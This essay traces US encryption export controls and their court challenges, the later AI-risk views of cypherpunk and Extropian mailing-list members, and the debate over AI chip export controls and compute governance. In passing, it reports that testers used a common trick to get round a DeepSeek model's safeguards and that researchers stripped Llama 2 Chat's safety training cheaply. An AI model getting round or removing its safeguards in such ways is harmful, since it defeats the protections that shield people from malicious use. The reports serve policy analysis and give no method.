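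Judge Betty Fletcher's reasons in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* were mainly about procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which Fletcher (1999) considered hardly a limit. An application could remain with the President indefinitely, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that programmers also write source code for each other to read, and that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a practical function.

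Her opinion was narrower than its reputation suggests. She expressed no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A court might permit a prior restraint in the exceptional case where publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, but the government had not claimed this about Snuffle, so she did not have to decide the question. A licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and a right to go to court might have passed her test.

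The opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the chief judge, Hug (1999), announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that a larger panel would rehear the case, and withdrew the earlier decision. The rehearing never happened. The government issued new rules in January 2000, and in April the court dismissed the appeal and sent the case back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003. Bernstein's campaign may well have influenced the new rules, but it left no appeal court precedent. Popular retellings tend to omit this. Blockworks' *Code is speech* doesn't mention the withdrawal, and credits Patel with a passage that Fletcher wrote. People who oppose licences for AI models also often cite the case.

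The appeal ruling that still stands is *Junger v. Daley*. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said he might need a licence for the electronic version. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) added that national security could outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. This was far more than Richey had required. The court did not decide whether the export controls passed this test, and it sent the case back to the lower court to be reconsidered under the new export rules.

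The law professor Robert Post thought the argument over paper and disks missed the point. In *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment*, Post (2000) separated the question of whether the First Amendment applies to a rule from the question of whether the rule violates it. He thought it plainly applied when people published code to discuss it, online or in print. But a customer who buys a program and runs it without reading the code is not taking part in a discussion, and Post saw little difference between regulating that sale and regulating computer hardware. By his reasoning, someone could fully support Bernstein and Junger and still have no constitutional objection to requiring a licence for a chip.

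### Why the government gave way

In 1996 the National Research Council published a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. Opponents of the controls expected little from it. The panel had sixteen members, including many former officials, and thirteen of the sixteen had security clearances. The clearances made its conclusions harder to dismiss, because officials had often hinted that critics would agree with them if they could see the secret evidence. The panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export products with DES encryption easily. It recommended that the government relax the controls step by step rather than end them.

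The administration next eased the controls, but grudgingly. When encryption licensing moved from the State Department to Commerce in 1996, many of the licensing staff moved with it. Commerce also denied encryption software several exemptions that it gave other software, including those for published material and for products already available abroad. In 1997 and 1998, companies could export DES if they promised to build key recovery into later products.

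In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine it had built for under $250,000 could find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. John Gilmore, a founder of the cypherpunks, led the project. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second and could try every possible key in nine days. Two months later the government relaxed its rules on 56-bit products. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost no more to build.

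Foreign competition also weakened the government's case. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. It also cites Brokat, a German company that had won half of the European market for internet banking software after starting out by offering banks stronger encryption than the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this research. The survey did not measure how many people used the products, and an earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated the world market.

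In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau point out that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. They also think the intelligence agencies had lost interest. Officials had publicly defended the controls by citing drug dealers and terrorists, so their proposals came to suit police with a court order for one suspect and were little help to an agency that wanted to sift foreign traffic in bulk.

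Open-source software further weakened the controls. The rules were written for companies that owned a finished product and could lose their licence. Software written by volunteers in a dozen countries had no such owner, and if an American operating system came without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The Pentagon also wanted the controls changed because it was trying to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build in good security that they could not export.

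The January 2000 rule was a compromise. A company that submitted a retail product for review could ship it if the government did not respond within 30 days. Anyone could post open-source encryption code as long as they notified the government. But products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, and companies still needed a licence to sell foreign governments many products that they could sell freely to foreign businesses. Those networks and governments were the NSA's main targets. When the European Union lifted controls on most of its encryption trade that June, the United States did the same within weeks.

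After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg challenged the new policy by calling for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

### Did the controls fail?

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from any foreigner determined to get it. PGP was free, and by 1999 foreign companies could choose from well over a hundred other strong products. The market kept spreading, and *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 619 organisations selling encryption products, two-thirds of them outside the United States.

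Most people, though, used whatever came with their computer, and the controls worked better in their case. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography abroad and at home, and judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their judgement is more credible because opponents usually had more to gain from calling the controls useless. The U.S. Department of Commerce similarly argued in 2001 that a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, so controls on those companies could still be very effective.

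Nobody knows how long the export rules delayed strong encryption. They kept it out of most exported mass-market software from 1992, when the 40-bit deal began, until 2000, but they weren't the only obstacle. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, calls the patents on public-key methods a major barrier for two decades, and the RSA patent expired only in September 2000. Customers were also slow to ask for security. Even without the export rules, encryption spread gradually, and the encrypted share of web pages loaded by Firefox users reached half only in early 2017. The rules therefore delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by at most eight years in that period, and probably by a good deal less.

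Most of what the government gained from the delay is secret. Some figures on ordinary policing suggest that officials had exaggerated the danger. According to the official count cited by Blaze, police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. The count dates from before messaging apps began to encrypt everything by default, and it leaves out foreign intelligence, which was the original purpose of the controls.

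Some of the harm from the controls came much later. To comply with the rules, programmers in the 1990s had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into the software that secures web connections. Nobody needed these options after 2000, but many servers and browsers still supported them. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK ("Factoring RSA Export Keys"). An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could make them use a 512-bit RSA key, which by then cost about $100 in rented computing time to break. Logjam, announced that May, exploited the export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key, and affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Many of the people exposed were Americans, whom the export rules had never been meant to restrict.

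The harm arose because the controls allowed exports with weak encryption, which led companies to write weak ciphers into products used worldwide. A flat ban on exports would have cost companies more sales but would not have had this effect.

Encryption has stayed on the Commerce Control List. By 2002 officials required licences mainly for code-breaking tools and for products that let buyers insert their own cipher, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). Today a company can usually classify an ordinary consumer product itself, without waiting for the government, and since 2021 most people who publish open-source code with standard ciphers have not had to send a notice. Exporters still generally need a licence to export to heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea, and to sell code-breaking tools and some network equipment to many foreign governments.

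## Mailing-list members who later took positions on AI risk

Members of the Cypherpunks and Extropians lists were already arguing about AI when the government gave up most of its encryption controls in 2000. Nine of the best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Wei Dai, Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Nick Szabo, Mark S. Miller, Max More and Perry Metzger. Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who once opposed government suppression of AI and now demands limits on AI chips. Metzger, More and Hanson still argue against restricting AI. The others are harder to classify, and Finney died eight years before the first chip rule.

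### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's politics in 1999 suited the Extropians list. That April, he forwarded a petition against Australian rules on internet content (Yudkowsky 1999, *POL*). In September his email signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians", and in November he was looking into starting a PGP-encrypted discussion list.

Even then, Yudkowsky objected to suppressing research but not to stopping dangerous technology from spreading. He was also prepared to use regulation tactically, writing that if other members succeeded in getting AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for rules on nanotechnology.

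By 2023 he wanted governments to stop the research itself. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time*, he called on them to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful models. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, lowered over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments and armies would get no exemption, and every GPU sold would be tracked.

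In 1999 he had argued that a ban would hand the technology to whoever ignored it, giving Iraq as an example. The 2023 essay answers that objection by proposing that countries sign agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and that they fear a breach more than a war. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that in an online debate in January 2026 he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply.

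This reflects a change in Yudkowsky's view of AI. In the late 1990s he expected a mind much smarter than ours to work out what was right and act on it, so he wanted to build one soon. He later decided that intelligence doesn't guarantee this, and began to work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to share human values. Mindplex reports that he now considers that project a failure because developers build models whose workings nobody can inspect.

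His view of government power may have changed much less. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they accept the charge and add, "It does not bring us joy to say it." They suggest that the law might let a person own about eight unmonitored H100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H200. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would hinder only a few people's projects. They argue that setting it too low would burden those people, but setting it too high would kill everyone.

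That comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely. The proposal also goes well beyond hardware, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to find ways to train dangerous systems on fewer chips and want to ban that research too. Such a ban would face the free-speech objection that Karn and Bernstein raised in the 1990s.

Yudkowsky's position also differs from current US chip policy, because he would stop American companies as well as foreign ones. Export controls leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can afford, and officials defend the controls partly as a way to stay ahead of China.

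### Metzger, More and Hanson

In May 1994 someone posted the arms export rules on "defense services" to the Cypherpunks list. These services included training foreigners, even inside the United States. Metzger (1994), in *The ITARs*, called this "a grotesque denial of my first amendment rights" and wondered about holding an open cryptography class as civil disobedience. In *Hacking the ITARs* (1994), another member replied that the rules exempted published information, so he could probably teach from a book. But they classed software separately, and he might break the law if he let foreign students exchange programs.

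Metzger later ran the mailing list on which Bitcoin's unknown inventor announced the currency in 2008. CryptoCoinsNews describes him as an uncompromising libertarian who called himself a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". He is now chairman of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington group formed to oppose what its *About Us* page calls an escalating panic around AI. The same page says he runs an AI startup, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

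The group set out its position in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) argues that most claims about extreme AI risk lack evidence, and that the law should punish misuse rather than restrict the technology. The group compares this to banning drunk driving but not cars. May had made a similar argument about closed doors. The group also wants the federal government to override state AI laws and stay out of AI treaties.

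The group is milder on exports than Metzger was in 1994. It says that export policies on AI should be "finely tuned so they target adversaries without damaging American interests", and that friendly countries should be able to buy American hardware. The complaint about "sweeping restrictions" fits the AI Diffusion Rule well, which set worldwide quotas and was then due to bind companies in two months. Metzger did not sign the document, so it may not match his opinion in every detail, but the organisation he chairs accepts export controls aimed at China while opposing nearly every other restriction on AI.

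More has stayed closer to the Extropian position he helped to write. In a comment on the newsletter *Roots of Progress*, he called the precautionary principle "disastrous". That principle holds, roughly, that a new technology should wait until its backers can show it is safe. More devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose it. In 2023 he published an article that set the existential risk of AI against its "existential opportunity". In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) thought More had made the choice too stark and took him to be offering only two options, to stop advanced AI or to hurry towards its benefits.

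In the 2026 debate, More told Yudkowsky that everyone alive is dying of old age and that advanced AI could help. Yudkowsky used the same argument against a nanotechnology ban in 1996, but he has dropped it because he now expects advanced AI to kill people rather than save them. These arguments do not include any position More may have taken on chip exports.

Hanson, an economist, never objected to government interception on principle. In August 1994, as a first-year graduate student at Caltech, he asked the Cypherpunks list for figures on the cost of Clipper chips. In *Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates*, Hanson (1994) argued by analogy that nobody minds if the police pay willing informants, but people would certainly object if the law required everyone to inform, even if they were paid a price set by a court.

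Hanson wanted the figures for an article, *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?* (1994), that tried to estimate the value of wiretaps. He estimated that American police and intelligence agencies spent about $80 million a year on them. He assumed that a police force with a fixed budget buys whatever helps it most. On that assumption, the benefit of wiretaps to society is the difference between the most the police would pay for them and what they do pay. If the police would pay up to twice as much, the benefit is $80 million a year.

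The FBI's claims implied a benefit of around $1.2 billion a year. Hanson calculated that this could be right only if the police were willing to pay 17 times the current price for a wiretap. He doubted that they would pay even six times the price, since they could use informants or hidden microphones instead. He estimated that keeping telephones easy to tap would cost at least several billion dollars, and concluded that this was probably not worth the money. But he was happy for phone companies to sell wiretaps to the police at a market price.

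On AI too, Hanson points to harms that other people leave out. In *AI Risk Again*, a blog post from March 2023, he feared that slowing AI down might prevent progress altogether, rather than only delay it as those in favor assume. His example was nuclear power, where he thought regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios had prevented most of the technology's potential for seventy years. In April 2023, he wrote in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that he would rather deal with the problems of advanced AI once people understood them better.

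This is an argument against slowing AI, and it doesn't settle what Hanson should think about chip exports. A licence rule that sends chips to Texas instead of Shanghai might leave worldwide AI progress about the same. To judge such a rule, he would count its costs, as he did with Clipper.

### Members who are harder to place

Bostrom, a philosopher, became one of the most influential writers on AI risk. In February 1999 he was finishing a list of frequently asked questions and needed a sentence on Extropian politics. He copied one from More's list of answers, which said that Extropians opposed authoritarian social control and favoured the decentralisation of power. He added that he would use it only if the Extropy Institute thought it a fair description of "their politics". He was describing other people's opinions and did not give his own, so this is not evidence that he once shared them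 and later changed his mind.

Twenty years later Bostrom published a paper about inventions that might let almost anyone destroy civilisation. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* (Dan TheBookMan, 2019), a post to the Extropians' later list, quotes a press summary in which he proposes stronger global governance. The thread's title shows that the prospect of total surveillance alarmed its readers. His proposal is very different from the sentence he borrowed from More in 1999, but he used that sentence to describe the Extropians, which is no evidence that he ever believed it. The paper's argument is also much more general than a case for chip controls.

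Dai moved from cryptography to AI safety more gradually. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places him on the Cypherpunks list from 1994 to 1996, on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, and since 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site used by much of the AI safety community. His home page, *Wei Dai*, lists his writing on AI safety beside PipeNet, a design for anonymous communication, and b-money, a scheme that would let people with untraceable pseudonyms pay each other and enforce contracts without outside help. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he discusses whether the wisdom of advanced AIs will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding and mathematics.

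In 1995 Dai wanted to build technology that would make government control impossible. He could be very worried about AI today and still distrust any government that offered to control it. His work on AI safety shows that his interests changed, but it is much weaker evidence that his politics did.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford, took part in both the earlier discussions of encryption and the later ones about AI risk. In November 1998 he replied to Finney, who had worked on early versions of PGP. Finney had described two ways to settle how much privacy people would have. Society could leave it to a technological contest between spies and their targets, or different communities could choose their own rules and see which worked best. Finney liked the second idea but thought it might be unstable, because people would be tempted to cheat and the laws of physics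 would make cheating easier. Sandberg wrote that strong encryption should be freely available, because if only a small group had it, they would try to keep their advantage.

Opponents of AI regulation now have a similar fear. *The Alliance for the Future Manifesto* warns that the other side could limit AI to "a small number of well-connected elites". Sandberg has not joined them. An unsigned summary of the 2026 debate, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), puts him between Yudkowsky and More. By that account, he considers the risks real but thinks several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough.

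Finney died in August 2014, so any claim about his position on chip controls is a guess. Szabo is best known for the idea of smart contracts, agreements that carry themselves out automatically. According to CryptoCoinsNews, at an Extropy Institute conference in 2001 he gave the example of a car bought on credit, with a key that might work only while the buyer kept up the payments. Some people now propose AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence, which is much the same mechanism. But Szabo's buyer agreed to the condition when signing for the car, while a government would impose the condition on the chip, so his example doesn't show what he would think of the proposal. Szabo and Miller, a computer scientist who works on secure programming, should not be counted as supporters or opponents without clear statements from them on AI chips.

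### Conversion or replacement

These nine people offer little evidence that a movement switched from opposing state control of technology to supporting it. Yudkowsky fits that description best, and even he had favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technology since 1999. Some people on the lists never opposed all state control. Hanson would have let the police buy wiretaps, and Edwin Evans and den Otter were open to curbs on nanotechnology or AI while the encryption controls were still in force. People in the AI safety community who inherited their views, if there are any, would not have had to change position to support AI controls.

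Many supporters of chip controls came from outside the mailing lists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the fullest cases for governing AI through its hardware, and none of the nine list members is among its nineteen authors. Several of the nineteen worked at OpenAI or at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Yoshua Bengio came to the subject from machine learning and Diane Coyle from economics. One author list cannot show where a whole community came from, and some of the nineteen may have read the old lists. But a critic who accuses such people of betraying the cypherpunks would first have to show that they once shared the cypherpunks' views.

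We cannot judge from the famous names how common each path was. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an introduction to a searchable archive, repeats Wikipedia's list of eleven notable members. Those eleven are roughly one in 180 of the some 2,000 people in the original archive. The Cypherpunks list also reached nearly 2,000 subscribers at its peak in the late 1990s, according to Discourse Magazine.

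Fame probably also biases the sample toward members who worry about AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are well known largely because of what they wrote about AI risk. A member who had the same politics in 1996, never changed their views and went on to a career in database software would not appear on Wikipedia's list.

A fair test would look up what everyone in the archives, including obscure members, later said about chips. It would still miss the first years of the Extropians list. In June 1999 Yudkowsky was appalled to learn from an older member that it had begun as a private list for paying subscribers, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days.

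## Why many AI safety researchers support controls on chips

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Sastry et al., 2024) treats the failure to control encryption as a reason to control chips instead. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. The paper accepts that governments are bad at controlling information, because anyone can easily copy data or a published algorithm. Its example is the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. It argues that chips are easier to control because nobody can download one, and two people cannot use a chip's full capacity at once.

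The 2024 paper "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argued that chips have four properties that help a government regulate AI. Large collections of them are easy to detect, their owners can keep other people from using them, officials can measure their computing power, and very few companies can make them.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the largest class, existed in 2023. Satellites can find such buildings but can't show what the computers inside are doing, and a determined government might build one underground.

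Finding large data centres helps less if a developer can split one training run among many small ones. Training normally needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research at Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity. It isn't clear whether such methods can keep up with the largest conventional runs, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model on home computers, which would let regulators keep concentrating on data centres.

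Access to a chip is much easier to control than access to a finished model. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He adds that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

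Sastry and colleagues recognised this problem when they compared AI chips to uranium. Inspectors have tracked uranium and the plants that enrich it for decades, with fair success. A nuclear bomb design is of little use without the material, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive step of training it.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed, so a rule can set a numerical limit. However, training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a fixed limit becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, matching a month-long run on 100,000 H200s two years later would take a month on about 11,000 of the same chips at the slow end, or about 28 at the fast end.

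Developers can also improve a model without a bigger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions letting a model work longer on each question, which limits on training do not count. It also mentions distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

Sastry and colleagues anticipated the objection that better algorithms would weaken chip controls by reducing the compute needed to train a given model. They argued that better algorithms help the richest developers too. As long as more compute produces better models, the best ones will come from a few companies with enormous data centres, and a government can regulate those companies even after last year's best model has become cheap to reproduce. Controls then give society time, which it should use to prepare its defences. This works if the main danger comes from the leading developers,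 but it works less well if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a deadly virus, because a model with that ability does not become safer when a better one appears.

Of the reasons for controlling chips, the concentration of suppliers has held up best. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods on the international list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company makes the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But a dominant supplier may not know who its customers are. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies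 to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

### Keeping a lead over China

Anthropic wants the United States to tighten the controls, especially by stopping smuggling and closing Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. It thinks this could give American developers a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit on their power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the plan to sell H200s to China, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

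Anthropic also argues for a lead on safety grounds. If Chinese developers are only just behind, it says, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, and a long lead over China would not relieve that pressure. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. Besides seeking a lead, Anthropic, along with OpenAI, supported a call in July 2026 for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in AI ability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

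The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, is best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, says its purpose is to maintain American leadership in AI and protect against threats to national security. The fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that the United States is ahead because it has 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 per cent. It doesn't mention extinction, a pause or a treaty. Lobbyists choose arguments that will persuade members of Congress, so we can infer little from the omission about what the fund's staff fear most.

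In *Compute Policy*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls compute a strategic resource like oil and steel. Much of IAPS's work concerns enforcement. In a blog post listed in IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation asked Congress to give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money.

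People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, can find the argument about China especially strong. The post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to AI safety, argues that the more important AI will be, the more it matters that free countries get it first.

### Preventing misuse

Some supporters are more concerned about what people will do with the chips than about who is ahead. The CAIS Action Fund says that China has used advanced AI chips to track Uyghurs, and that American chips have turned up in Russian military equipment in Ukraine. It also cites an American company that paid $140 million because its chip software was used for Chinese simulations of hypersonic missiles. The last two examples are weaker support for controls on AI chips, because the Action Fund doesn't say that the chips in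 the Russian equipment were AI chips, and the missile case concerned software.

Anthropic worries about terrorists and criminals as well as governments. It cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese developers often release their models' weights, and anyone with the weights can remove any safeguards.

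But American companies release weights too. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. They also warn that some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train, under a thousandth of the usual 10²⁶ threshold. A limit on chip exports may delay a foreign developer that needs a huge cluster, but it will do little to restrict a small biological model or one whose weights an American company has already released.

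### Making a pause possible

MIRI wants governments to be able to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, including in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). Each government would want proof that the others were complying. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would help to know where the chips are, how people are using them and what the resulting models can do.

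Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, though he does not ask them to use it now. He thinks they are losing that option as chips spread and training gets cheaper. He supports stronger enforcement of export controls because smuggled chips leave no records for inspectors to follow. He would also allow exports of chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later, since a few known factories are easier to watch than many. He admits that the great powers are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them for nuclear weapons despite deeply distrusting each other.

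If China offered to open all its data centres to foreign inspectors, Barnett would have much less reason to keep chips out of the country, because he mainly wants to know where they are and what they are used for. Anthropic would still have a reason to keep them out, since Chinese developers could use the inspected chips to catch up. Barnett and Anthropic support similar policies now largely because China has made no such offer.

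IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends location checks to enforce existing export controls by catching smugglers, and adds that the checks could also make new kinds of regulation possible.

### Objections from inside the community

One of the more careful objections to chip controls came from alesziegler, a contributor to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which includes many people who work on AI safety. In a post defending the decision to let China buy H200 chips, alesziegler argues that if superintelligence may be near, the world needs an immediate pause, which requires trust between the United States and China. Export controls damage that trust, alesziegler argues, and make sense only to someone confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well, a belief alesziegler finds "wholly unfounded".

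The post also expresses doubt that China would ever sign a treaty that left it permanently behind. An equal treaty would require the United States to give up its lead, and the more successful the controls are, the more it would have to give up. This may be why, alesziegler suggests, the nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* instead links looser controls to a later arrival of superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close can therefore favour tighter controls to reach it first, or looser ones to negotiate a stop.

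Anthropic believes that talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead. A lead could give China a reason to bargain, but only if the American government also wants a bargain, and officials did not present the 2022 rule as a step towards a pause. But China has been under the controls for four years, so relaxing them now might restore less trust than alesziegler hopes.

Other critics think talk of an AI race has made the race worse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used fear of China to promote export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. It draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Sastry and colleagues thank for comments on their own work. This is awkward for safety groups that use the same fear to win support for chip controls, because legislators who share that fear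 may also conclude that America can't risk safety rules at home.

The extent of the AI safety community's responsibility for the controls is disputed. *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, an EA Forum post, relays a charge by Jacob Davis in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, played a key role in the October 2022 decision. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of compute as a chokepoint to AI alignment circles, including a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. But the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to rivals early in the Cold War, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Officials therefore did not need safety researchers to think of the policy, though researchers may have helped them see why AI chips mattered.

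Chip controls may also encourage China to build its own chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that this could eventually create a separate supply chain and make it harder for anyone to govern AI through compute. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. That shows China wanted independence anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder. A Chinese chip industry would be a bigger problem for MIRI than for Anthropic. If it lagged far behind, the American lead would remain intact, but inspectors enforcing a treaty would still have to track its chips.

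The controls also strain relations among researchers. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Substack essay, responds to a critic named Zilan, who asked why people so readily assume that someone from China will help with research on export controls. It agrees that nobody should expect such help but argues that the controls reduce existential risk.

The oldest objection to chip controls, and the closest to the Extropians' distrust of central control, is that whoever controls compute will have too much power. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that companies could turn the rules against competitors, governments could use them to suppress dissent, and hackers could take over a system for switching chips off remotely. They would therefore not regulate consumer hardware. They estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI data-centre chips. They also recommend court review and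 public comment on new rules, but US export law does not require public comment before a chip rule takes effect.

Barnett's plan shows how hard the problem is to avoid. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to track. This would give a few corporations, some of which develop AI themselves, control of more of the world's compute. In the same paper, he expects AI companies to use their growing power to lobby against restraint.

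### Replies to the encryption comparison

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a bill that would make companies verify that exported AI chips are still in authorised places, and directly answers the comparison with the 1990s. Critics have called the bill a second Clipper chip. CSIS, for example, argues that Clipper damaged the reputation of American technology and let foreign companies market themselves as more trustworthy, and that tracked AI chips could do the same.

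The CAIS Action Fund replies that Clipper needed special hardware, while a software update could add a location check to existing chips. Clipper was designed to let the police read private messages, but a location check would show only roughly where a chip is. Clipper was a government programme with a secret cipher, whereas companies would run the location checks and report to the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

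The limit on what anyone learns is the strongest of these points, since Clipper's opponents were defending the privacy of conversations. The point about hardware is weaker. In Timothy May's story about home cameras, the danger was a link to the outside that a government could later make compulsory, and a software update can create such a link faster than a new chip can. The Action Fund also leaves out a difference in Clipper's favour, which is that Clipper was voluntary while the Chip Security Act would be binding.

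It stresses that the bill does not require a kill switch and that a chip would keep working if someone moved it. Other safety researchers want stricter controls. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function.

In an interview quoted in *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, repeats its general distinction between information, which can be copied, and chips, which are physical. On this view, someone who opposed encryption controls as futile can consistently support chip controls. The distinction does not address Wei Dai's objection to government control itself.

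The distinction also doesn't help when safety researchers want to restrict knowledge. Barnett thinks that a pause of more than a few months would probably need limits on AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on compute. He suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but concedes that this would fail if the researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

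## From anonymous digital cash to identity checks for cloud computing

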